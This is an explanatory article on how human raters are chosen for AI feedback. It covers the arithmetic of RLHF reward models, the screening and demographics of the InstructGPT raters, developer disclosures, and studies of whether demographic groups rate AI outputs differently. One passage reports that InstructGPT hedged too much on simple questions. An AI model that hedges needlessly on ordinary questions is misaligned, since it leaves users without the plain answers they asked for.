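# Choosing human raters for AI feedback, and whether the groups they are drawn from are fixed

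## What do human raters do for AI systems, and who are they?

Raters are people who label, score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use raters to train a model and then to check whether the training worked. A smaller number of people advise on what a model ought to do in general. Much of what these people judge has no agreed right answer. Whether a joke is offensive, or which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder, may depend on who is judging. This is why people ask who the raters are, whether the pool should include more kinds of people, and whether gender, race, age or politics is a sound basis for choosing them.

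### Training feedback

The best-documented training method that uses raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict the next word of internet text, and put it through three stages.

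In the first stage, raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second, raters ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to be higher for answers that raters would prefer. The third stage used no new human ratings. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its stage-one version.

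The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Turned round, with $p$ for the share of raters who prefer A, it gives the difference in reward:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

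An even split gives a difference of 0, a 73% share gives about 1, and a 90% share gives about 2.2. Training reaches these values by gradually reducing the reward model's average loss over many comparisons. The loss for each pair is $-\ln P(\text{winner preferred to loser})$, and the average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share. In practice, as Ouyang and colleagues report, most comparisons were each labelled by a single contractor because of cost, so the share comes from many similar pairs and not from a vote on each one.

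The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but nothing about who rated them. Suppose a pool holds 60 people from one group who all prefer A and 40 from another who all prefer B. The reward difference is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, exactly what it would be if each of the 100 people were individually torn and chose A six times in ten. Reverse the group sizes and the sign flips. (Real groups rarely split so cleanly.)

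A 60/40 split among raters also doesn't produce a 60/40 mix of answers. The third stage trains the model towards whichever answer scores higher, and only the drift penalty limits this. OpenAI gave that penalty a weight of 0.02. If we leave out a term for ordinary text prediction that the InstructGPT runs also used, the theoretically optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{0.41/0.02}$, a factor in the hundreds of millions. Actual training stops far short of that optimum but moves in the same direction, so a modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the preferred answer nearly every time.

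Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred output of each pair more probable, and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so the make-up of the rater pool affects it in the same way.

### Judging finished systems, and advising on rules

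Raters also evaluate models after training. In InstructGPT's main result, raters preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

Sometimes the raters' answers are the standard a model is judged against. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action, asked ten people about each, and compared their choices with the advice of 25 language models. Where nearly all the people agreed, some frontier models still recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases. Where the people split about evenly, repeated answers from a single model agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. One would expect this kind of narrowing from the reward arithmetic, but the experiment did not test its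 cause. Asking a different ten people could change which answers count as misaligned.

The third job is to advise on rules. Members of a value-elicitation panel say what a system should do in general, rather than which of two outputs is better. There is a separate dispute about whom such a panel represents.

### How a pool comes about

Raters come from a labour industry rather than a random sample of the public. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues describe digital labour platforms and outsourcing companies that hand out the work, often to regions far from where developers build the systems. A research summary at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that crowdwork platforms once handled most of this work, but private firms that employ full-time raters have been on the rise.

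OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues describe the screening test in an appendix. The researchers flagged sensitive passages and ranked outputs themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also graded each candidate's written answers to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Finally, because they could not hire by demographic criteria "for legal reasons", the researchers asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

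Screening raters by how often they agree with the researchers is an easy way to catch people who click at random. It also excludes people who read carefully but judged differently, because both groups get the same score.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered. OpenAI hired a second set of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. But both groups preferred InstructGPT so strongly that differences in their outlook on contested material would hardly show. OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the unseen raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training set. The gap is small, but all five groups came from the same pool, so the test gives no estimate of accuracy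 for people outside it.

The instructions given to raters also shape the data. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The researchers found that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, different raters following the same instructions might well have led to the same hedging.

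Raters also differ in how much they label. OpenAI kept its team small so that researchers could talk to people who did the job full-time. Open platforms often don't cap how much one person may label, so 30 people in a pool of 500 could do most of the work. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that a dataset may then reflect mainly the opinions of its most prolific contributors.

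### Who the InstructGPT raters were

OpenAI sent its roughly 40 raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Ouyang and colleagues published the answers as percentages, which makes them look more reliable than they are. The right-hand column below converts the percentages back to numbers of respondents.

| Answer | Published share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 10 of 19 |
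| White | 31.6% | 6 of 19 |
| Latinx | 15.8% | 3 of 19 |
| Black | 10.5% | 2 of 19 |
| East Asian | 5.3% | 1 of 19 |
| Filipino | 22% | 4 of 18 |
| Bangladeshi | 22% | 4 of 18 |
| American | 17% | 3 of 18 |
| Seven other nationalities | 5% each | 1 each of 18 |

The figures for gender and nationality fit only if 18 people answered those questions; the figures for the other questions fit 19. The ethnicity answers add up to more than 19, so some people must have ticked two. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree.

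The table has no entry for South Asians. Ten people called themselves Southeast Asian, but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The most likely explanation is that some of the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents chose the closest option, though emigrants and their children could account for part of the gap.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprint the table correctly but wrongly describe the pool as "almost half American and a third Filipino". Among those who answered, a sixth were American and just over a fifth were Filipino.

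Two years earlier, OpenAI had used another pool of raters to compare summaries of texts. In a survey reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 respondents from this pool were more likely to be white and American than those in the later pool.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT also reflected the preferences of people other than the raters. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled the edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and those customers came from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees.

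### What kind of sample is a rater pool?

In survey research, a group category is an attribute that someone records to sort people, such as "aged 25–34". A convenience sample is whoever is easiest to reach, such as the first 100 people who answer an online advertisement. For a quota sample, the recruiter sets a number for each category in advance and fills it with whoever turns up, such as 50 women and 50 men from that same advertisement. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a computer picks 1,000 addresses at random from a national register.

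Only a probability sample supports an ordinary margin of error for the whole population. A quota sample can match the census on gender and age and still consist entirely of people who like doing paid tasks online. The InstructGPT pool was a convenience sample that had passed a screening test. The pools on most crowdwork platforms are also convenience samples, many of them unscreened, and they can be far from representative. Fleisig and colleagues cite 2016 survey data in which American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were disproportionately white and young.

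Raters do not always need to represent the public. Rating chest X-rays, for example, requires radiologists, and a thousand randomly chosen citizens would be no use.

### What developers disclose now

Anthropic has published less detail about the raters for Claude Opus 5 than OpenAI gave in its 2022 appendix. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for the model has two sentences on crowd workers. In them, Anthropic says it engages these workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (the last means trying to make the model misbehave), and that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and keep safe workplaces.

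Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for the same model's release in the European Union, lists other sources of feedback. Anthropic may train on conversations from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or otherwise allow it. It may also use data from employees' use of internal versions, and it does use synthetic data from other models, some of them unreleased.

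Neither the crowd-worker section nor the summary gives the number of raters or their countries, ages or other group categories. They also don't explain how Anthropic screened the raters, how many people judged each item, or what rule combined several judgements into one. They don't give the shares of preference judgements that came from people and from models. These are one company's documents, and other developers may publish more or less.

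Feedback from users widens the pool of raters, but the pool is still a very large convenience sample and does not represent the public. González Barman and colleagues note that by January 2024 people in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers. They expect those people to be younger and better educated than the public, and the ones who bother to rate answers to be unrepresentative of users as a whole.

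Specialist raters are scarce even when the work is paid. One participant interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology data and still struggled to recruit them.

AI-written feedback replaces some human feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, a model judges outputs against a list of written principles. People write the principles instead of judging the outputs. González Barman and colleagues conclude that the method has much the same problem of whose input counts. Models are also taking over some evaluation. In the study of everyday dilemmas, a language model read each free-form answer and decided which of the two actions it recommended.

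Academic papers also leave out details about their raters. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025, report about 2,667 rating tasks. The papers frequently give the recruitment method and the amount of data, but often omit raters' training, pay, language proficiency and demographics. The omissions are worst in studies that evaluate models, though reporting improved overall during the period. The extraction had an agreement score of 0.606 against a human-checked standard, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement between two humans reading the same papers was only 0.585, which suggests that even careful readers often disagree about what a paper discloses about its raters.

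### Why diversity is rarely a recruiting aim

*A hunt for the Snark* (Kapania, Taylor and Wang, 2023) reports a survey of 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviews with 16. Most respondents accepted that a rater's background can affect a dataset, but few acted on this when recruiting. According to Wang's (2023) summary of the study, they tended to choose raters by language or location and seldom by experience of the subject.

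Some of the reasons were about the work itself. Practitioners thought many tasks had a right answer, so it should not matter who gave it, and they saw objectivity as a skill that raters could learn through training and clear instructions. When raters disagreed, practitioners suspected vague guidelines or poor work. Plenty of labelling tasks do have right answers, but fewer than one might think. Fleisig and colleagues cite image-labelling research in which people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

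Other reasons were practical. Practitioners reached raters through third-party platforms, which often passed on little about who the raters were. Privacy rules limited what anyone could ask; a participant in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* also said that some questions about raters' lives "might even be illegal to ask" in a given country. Deadlines and budgets pushed practitioners towards a bigger dataset rather than a more varied pool of raters. The few who did recruit for diversity had trouble deciding which social categories were relevant and justifying the expense.

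Kapania and colleagues trace all this to an assumption that data should mirror one objective world and that raters are instruments for recording it. Their findings don't depend on that explanation, because cost, law and distance would discourage recruiting for diversity even among people who thought every label was a matter of perspective. The sample is also small, and the study predates ChatGPT, when raters typically labeled data rather than chose between two chatbot replies. *The Consensus Trap (2026)*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, makes a similar complaint about more recent practice, but Kapania and Wang are among its authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

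## Do members of different groups rate AI outputs differently?

Developers could safely ignore who their raters were if different groups gave much the same ratings. Researchers have tested whether they do by collecting ratings from people who also reported their gender, age, race or country. They have found differences, but most are small, and the groups that stand out change from task to task. Some of the evidence comes from ratings of text written by people rather than AI, though judging a rude comment is much like judging a rude chatbot reply.

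### Differences in average scores

POPQUORN, one of the broadest datasets, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies (Pei and Jurgens, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023). Prolific matched them to the US population on sex, age and race, making this a quota sample. A different group of raters did each of four tasks: scoring Reddit comments for offensiveness, scoring work emails for politeness, rewriting emails to sound more polite, and answering reading-comprehension questions.

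In the offensiveness task, 262 people each scored 50 comments from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression that compared scores for the same comment. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher on average than Asian raters of the same gender, age band and education, while White raters scored them 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's scores did not differ measurably.

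Education mattered more for politeness, where raters with a college degree scored emails about 0.15 points lower than those who had finished only high school. Groups differed even in reading comprehension, where most questions had a correct answer, so not all differences between groups are differences in values. Black and Hispanic raters did worse than Asian raters, and Pei and Jurgens note that the gaps mirror known inequalities in American education.

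Black raters also scored emails as more polite, by 0.19 points. They may have judged both kinds of text differently, but a habit of using the upper end of any five-point scale would produce the same pattern. A rater who adds half a point to every output still ranks the outputs in the same order, so the comparisons that a reward model learns from would not change. However, the added half point would change the results of a safety evaluation that rejects everything scoring above 3.

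The estimates are also less certain than they look, because the regression treats one person's 50 scores as independent. If lasting differences in how easily people take offence account for a tenth of the remaining variation, the true standard errors would be about $\sqrt{1 + 49 \times 0.1} \approx 2.4$ times the published ones. The gap between Black and Asian raters would then no longer be statistically significant, though the gap for people in their early sixties still would be.

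Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with those from an earlier project that used the same comments. White raters' average scores correlated with the earlier scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that the earlier raters were mostly White. But each comment had fewer than nine new ratings. In a sample matched to the US population, perhaps six of these came from White raters and one from a Black rater. Averaging six scores reduces noise, and at the level of agreement in this dataset, that alone would raise a correlation of 0.4 for a single score to around 0.6.

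Researchers have also found differences between regions of the world. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated social media comments, in a dataset that later work calls D3. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average offensiveness rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in the Sinosphere, a region that includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, although individuals differed far more than regions did. Giving half the raters a written definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the regional gaps but didn't close them.

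The study was in English, and raters had to read and write it well, so the Egyptian raters may not resemble most Egyptians. *D3CODE* (2024), a later description of the dataset, says the researchers chose countries for cultural variety but also had to consider where their recruitment panel could reach people. China was an outlier, with an average below 0.6. More than two-thirds of its raters were aged 30 to 50, so the low scores could reflect either national norms or an unusual pool of raters. The regional differences held when Davani and colleagues left China out.

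In the largest of these studies on AI outputs, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE from 1,000 generated images and their prompts. Each rater scored about 50 images twice, once for how harmful the rater found the image and once for how harmful other people would find it. On the first question, a woman's score was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. On the second question, the gender and race figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so a developer can shrink the gap between groups by changing the question.

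Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how many decisions such gaps would change. They simulated evaluations in which five raters judge each image and their average score decides whether it is safe. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters would each be likely to flag for bias 24 to 28 images (5–6%) that a panel drawn from everyone else would pass.

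### Agreement within a group

Two groups can have the same average score and still disagree about which outputs are bad. To detect this, researchers measure how often raters agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because people who label nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often pairs of raters actually disagree about an item, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters call 90% of replies safe, two random labels differ 18% of the time. If pairs of raters actually differ 15% of the time, alpha is $1 - 0.15/0.18$, or about 0.17. If raters called only half the replies safe, random labels would differ 50% of the time, and the same 15% disagreement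 rate would give an alpha of 0.70. In POPQUORN, alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a group has a shared perspective of its own. It uses alpha to measure agreement among the group's members, then uses a version of alpha that compares only member-outsider pairs to measure agreement between members and outsiders. Dividing the first number by the second gives the group association index. An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders.

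An index above 1 could be due to chance, especially in a small group. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore keep the ratings in place, randomly shuffle the raters' demographic profiles and recalculate the index. They repeat this many times to see what values chance alone produces. They count a group's index as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are more extreme. Because they test many groups, they also report which results meet a stricter threshold, set by the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

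They applied the test to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had asked 123 Americans to judge every conversation on 16 safety criteria, then removed 19 raters for careless work. Since the remaining 104 all judged the same conversations, differences between groups could not be due to some groups rating worse material.

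On DICES-350, no age or gender group passed the significance test, and Latine raters were the only racial group that did. More groups passed when race and gender were combined. White men had the highest index, 1.26, and were the only group that still passed after correction. Latine women and Black women passed only before correction. Asian women had an index of 0.54 and White women 0.75, which means that they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. The index measures cohesion, so it doesn't show whether a group is strict or lenient. White men were lenient, labelling conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe.

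The results were different for the D3 comments, where raters from North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa passed even after correction. So did raters aged 18 to 30, while those aged 30 to 50 were less cohesive than expected by chance. Raters from the Arab countries, Latin America and Oceania passed only before correction. Those from the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere didn't pass at all, and neither did men or women as a whole.

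In DIVE, the groups that passed after correction were Black raters as a whole, Black millennials and Black members of Generation Z. None of the six combinations of gender and age passed even the looser test.

### Equal numbers or a match to the population?

DIVE recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. After removing careless raters, it had 637. If the sample had matched the population instead, a group that makes up 1% of the public would have had about six raters, too few to measure how well they agree.

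Having equal numbers of raters in each combination of age, gender and ethnicity also makes it easier to separate the effects of these traits. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for this balance across age and race but did not achieve it. In the final DICES-350 pool, 12 of the 21 Asian raters were millennials, compared with 2 of the 25 White raters. Some of the apparent difference between Asian and White raters could therefore be generational.

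The drawback of equal numbers is that the pool's overall average doesn't describe any actual population. In DIVE, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.77 for White raters and 1.2 for Black raters, with the other groups in between. Weighting the five ethnicities equally gives an average of 0.96. In a hypothetical country that was 60% White and 10% each of the others, the average would be 0.87. Anyone who wants a national figure from DIVE has to reweight the scores, while POPQUORN needs less reweighting because of its quotas.

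Neither design changes who signs up. DIVE's raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, had some education beyond school and had agreed to see disturbing material, so the people most upset by such images may not have taken part. The group labels are also imprecise, since Rastogi and colleagues recruited the "EastAsian" group from Prolific's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories.

Like the raters, the items in these studies were not typical. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images on which trained safety raters had disagreed, Davani and colleagues selected half their comments from those likely to be ambiguous, and POPQUORN's offensiveness task was weighted towards borderline comments. This is a sensible way to find disagreement, but it probably makes gaps between groups look larger than they would be on ordinary chatbot requests.

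### Results that conflict

DICES-350 and DIVE both concern the safety of AI outputs, and researchers have run the same test on them. The table compares the group association index for groups that appear in both datasets. One asterisk marks a result that was significant only before correction, and two mark a result that remained significant after it.

| Raters | Chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | Generated images (DIVE) |
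|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.06 | 1.12** |
| Latine | 1.14* | 0.99 |
| White | 0.91 | 1.06* |
| Black women | 1.13* | 1.12* |
| Latine women | 1.20* | 1.03 |
| White women | 0.75* | 1.14* |
| White men | 1.26** | 1.02 |

Only the result for Black women is about the same in both studies. White men go from the most cohesive group in the table to an unremarkable one, and White women go from unusually divided to unusually cohesive. Group membership may affect ratings of images differently from ratings of conversations. But the two studies also used different raters and answer scales, and DICES-350 had only nine White men, so chance could explain much of the change.

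Agreement within some political groups also varies between collections. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, ran the test by party and gender on two collections of online comments. Women agreed with each other less than expected about comments on cable news videos, but more than expected about comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The index for Democratic men fell from 1.15 in the first collection to 0.64 in the second. In both collections, Independents agreed among themselves more than expected, and Republican men less. In the second collection, the same five people judged all 20 comments in a batch, so a group like Democratic men would often have had only one or two members among them.

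### The danger of testing many groups

Prabhakaran and colleagues report the index for 20 groups in DICES-350, including combinations of race and gender. Their published formula counts shuffled values on only one side, whichever side the real value falls on. At a 5% threshold, a group with no shared perspective therefore has a 5% chance of passing because its index is unusually high and another 5% chance because it is unusually low. If none of the 20 groups had a shared perspective, we would expect about two to pass by chance, rather than the one that a 5% threshold suggests.

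Six groups passed, more than chance would usually produce. But the six results aren't independent, because 12 of the 22 Latine raters were Latine women, a group that also passed.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by ranking the p-values (here, the share of shuffled values more extreme than the real one). With 20 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005 and so on up to 0.05. The aim is to keep chance results to about 5% of those that pass. The text of *GRASP* describes D3 raters who gave their gender as "other" as significant after correction and recommends making non-binary raters a priority, but its table shows significance only before correction. There were 41 of these raters and about 130 batches of comments, so if raters were assigned to batches at random, only about six pairs of them would have judged the same comments.

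Searching individual items for group differences is even riskier. A researcher who tested 20 groups on each of 350 conversations would run 7,000 tests, and at a 5% threshold about 350 would look significant even if no groups differed. A list of the most striking conversations from those results would look convincing but be worthless. Correcting for the number of tests can also hide real differences in small groups. It is safer to name a few groups in advance and test them again on new raters.

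### Beliefs alongside identity

Gender and race may also stand in for what people believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied how raters' identities and beliefs relate to their ratings of toxic language. Pei and Jurgens cite it for significant differences by gender and race, whereas POPQUORN showed no gap between men and women on offensiveness. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* as evidence that raters' attitudes to racism affect how they label racist language. If so, the ratings of two people of the same race could differ predictably, and a pool balanced by race could still lean heavily towards one set of attitudes.

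Davani and colleagues found something similar across countries. Their raters filled in a 36-statement questionnaire on moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding contamination and degradation). Differences in these two concerns statistically accounted for part of the regional gap in offensiveness ratings. Within a country, someone who scored one point above the national average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the national average was larger, at 0.27, but not statistically significant, and 21 countries are too few to tell whether the average matters.

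Raters answered the moral questionnaire after judging the comments, and half an hour of reading insults might well make a person feel more strongly about care. Even if the beliefs came before the task, where raters grew up could have partly shaped them, in which case controlling for those beliefs would remove some of the cultural difference the study was meant to measure.

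## How much does group membership tell us about one rater's judgement?

Two groups can differ reliably in their average ratings even when membership tells us very little about any one rater. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring what an individual is like from their group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, credit the idea to a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. In their example from research on toxic language, white raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is.

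### Averages and individuals

The variation in a set of ratings has two parts: the distance between the groups' averages, and the spread of individuals around the average of their own group. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ inside each, the sum is

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{d^2}{4}}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

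Suppose two such groups rate a chatbot's reply on a five-point scale. Their averages differ by 0.5, and the standard deviation inside each group is 1.2. The between-group variance is $0.25/4 = 0.0625$ and the within-group variance is 1.44, so group membership explains about 4% of the total variance.

If we assume the ratings follow a normal curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing a rater's group reduces the typical error in guessing their score from 1.23 points to 1.20.

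If we compare the averages of 100 raters from each group, the standard error of the difference is $1.2 \times \sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.17, so the gap of 0.5 is 2.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. With 1,000 raters per group, the gap would be more than nine standard errors, yet membership would still explain 4% of the variance. A very small p-value can therefore come from a large sample, and it doesn't show that group membership predicts one rater's judgement well.

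Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in scores, so it tells a developer little about what one particular rater will think. The 0.5-point gap between the group averages matters more when choosing the pool, because adding raters doesn't cancel out a shift in the average. Moving from a pool split evenly between the groups to one drawn entirely from the higher-scoring group raises the expected score by 0.25 points. Even with only five raters from each group, the panel from the higher-scoring group would have the higher average about three times in four.

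The numbers in this example are invented, but real ones are similar. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Hu and Collier that raters' characteristics consistently explained less than 10% of the variance in ratings across several datasets.

### How much is personal habit?

Ratings within a group also vary for more than one reason. Some people are strict about every text they rate. Other variation comes from how a person reacts to a particular text, or from tiredness and mistakes.

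A re-analysis of POPQUORN suggests how large these lasting habits are. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) refitted Pei and Jurgens's regression on offensiveness ratings, then added a term for each rater's general tendency to score high or low. The estimated differences between groups barely changed; the gap between Black and Asian raters, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.19 points. But the standard error of that gap rose from 0.045 to 0.16, and none of the group differences that had been statistically significant remained so.

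The standard errors grew by a factor of about three and a half. With roughly 50 ratings per person, we would expect that increase if raters' lasting habits accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation not explained by the text and the group categories. The rough correction in the previous section assumed a tenth, so it was too small, and even the higher scores of people in their early sixties are now in doubt.

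The groups may still differ. The best estimate of the gap between Black and Asian raters remains 0.19, but 262 people, divided among several racial groups and about ten age bands, are too few to separate a group's tendency from the habits of the few people sampled from it.

### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Another way to measure how much group membership tells us about a rater's judgement is to train a model to predict people's ratings, then test whether adding their group categories improves its predictions. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues did this with 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to social media comments, simplifying each rating to toxic or non-toxic.

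Their baseline model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They then inserted layers shared by everyone in a group, such as all raters aged 25 to 34, and trained the model again. They ran separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation.

Extra layers might improve predictions just by giving a model more capacity, so the researchers also trained control versions with people shuffled among the groups at random. For raters aged 18 to 24, the baseline scored 59.4 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. The version with real age groups scored 60.4, and the shuffled version scored 60.5. For women, the three scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference between the versions was statistically significant for any group.

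One likely reason is that a person's own record already reflects the group's influence. In the earlier example, suppose that a quarter of the variance inside each group comes from lasting habits. After 20 ratings of comparable texts, the best prediction of someone's usual rating puts 87% of the weight on that person's own average and 13% on the group's. Predictions for two raters with identical records but from different groups would then differ by less than 0.07 points, compared with 0.5 points if neither had a record.

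The experiment therefore shows that group membership adds little when a model already has information about the individual rater. It leaves open whether group membership helps when the model has no other information about the rater. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that they tested one attribute at a time, and they expect larger benefits on comments about the groups being modelled than on toxicity in general.

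### Known raters and new ones

The 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues addressed two of these gaps, because it used combinations of attributes and tested on new people. The researchers pooled five datasets, including both POPQUORN rating tasks and DICES-350, for a total of 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each rating from one of four inputs:

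- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an identifier, such as "42", unique to the rater
- the text, the attributes and the identifier

When the texts were new but the raters had appeared in training, raters' attributes improved the model's predictions a little, and their identifiers improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the identifier alone. The identifier helped most where people disagreed, bringing the model's predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one.

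Neither kind of information helped much with new raters, who appeared for the first time in the test. This was inevitable for identifiers, because the model can use a rater's number only by connecting it with ratings that rater gave during training, and new raters had given none.

Giving the model a new rater's demographic profile produced a negligible gain over text alone. A Black woman in her fifties with a college degree, for example, may share that description with people in the training data, and if those people had rated similarly, the model could have applied the pattern to her.

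Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that attributes helped with known raters because rare combinations of attributes identified individual people. Even a coarse scheme with two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education has 144 possible profiles, and the POPQUORN offensiveness task had only 262 raters. Many raters in such a dataset have a profile that no one else shares. To test the idea, the researchers compared these raters with those who had one of the most common profiles. The gains came mainly from raters with unique profiles, with no consistent or substantial improvement for those with common ones.

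The model had mostly learned to recognise individual raters from their descriptions. A researcher who tested it only on known raters could easily have concluded instead that it had learned how demographic groups judge.

### Studies that find group categories useful

*When the Majority is Wrong (2023)* found nearly the reverse pattern. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic information improved its predictions of individual ratings over text alone, while identifiers made them worse. Raters in that study labelled 20 texts each on average, compared with at least 41 in each dataset of the 2025 experiment. This may be part of the explanation, since a model has less chance to learn a person's habits from 20 examples.

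*Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that a model predicted disagreement better from a text and a full set of demographics than from a text and a single attribute, and that age was the most informative feature when the model had only demographics. However, predicting whether raters will disagree about a comment is a different task from predicting which side one of them will take.

The most elaborate case for using group information comes from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model called DEM-MoE. The model contains several small networks, called experts. To predict each rating, a gate selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater's identity and the rater's group categories. The idea is that people from similar groups may judge in similar ways, so some experts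 can specialise in those groups.

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets. It had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity data. It also did well on offensiveness and on ratings of doctor-patient communication, two more tasks with a lot of disagreement. It tied with the best models for some attributes on politeness, and did worse on chatbot safety than a version of Llama trained on the text and a written profile.

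The three main experiments differ in what they measured and what they compared it with:

| Study | Ratings | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Toxicity of comments | Same model without groups, or with shuffled groups | Macro F1 | No significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Five subjective tasks | Same model with text only, or with an identifier | Macro F1 | Small gain for known raters, almost none for new ones |
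| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Five subjective tasks | Five models of different designs | Mean absolute error | Lowest error for all groups on toxicity, worse on safety |

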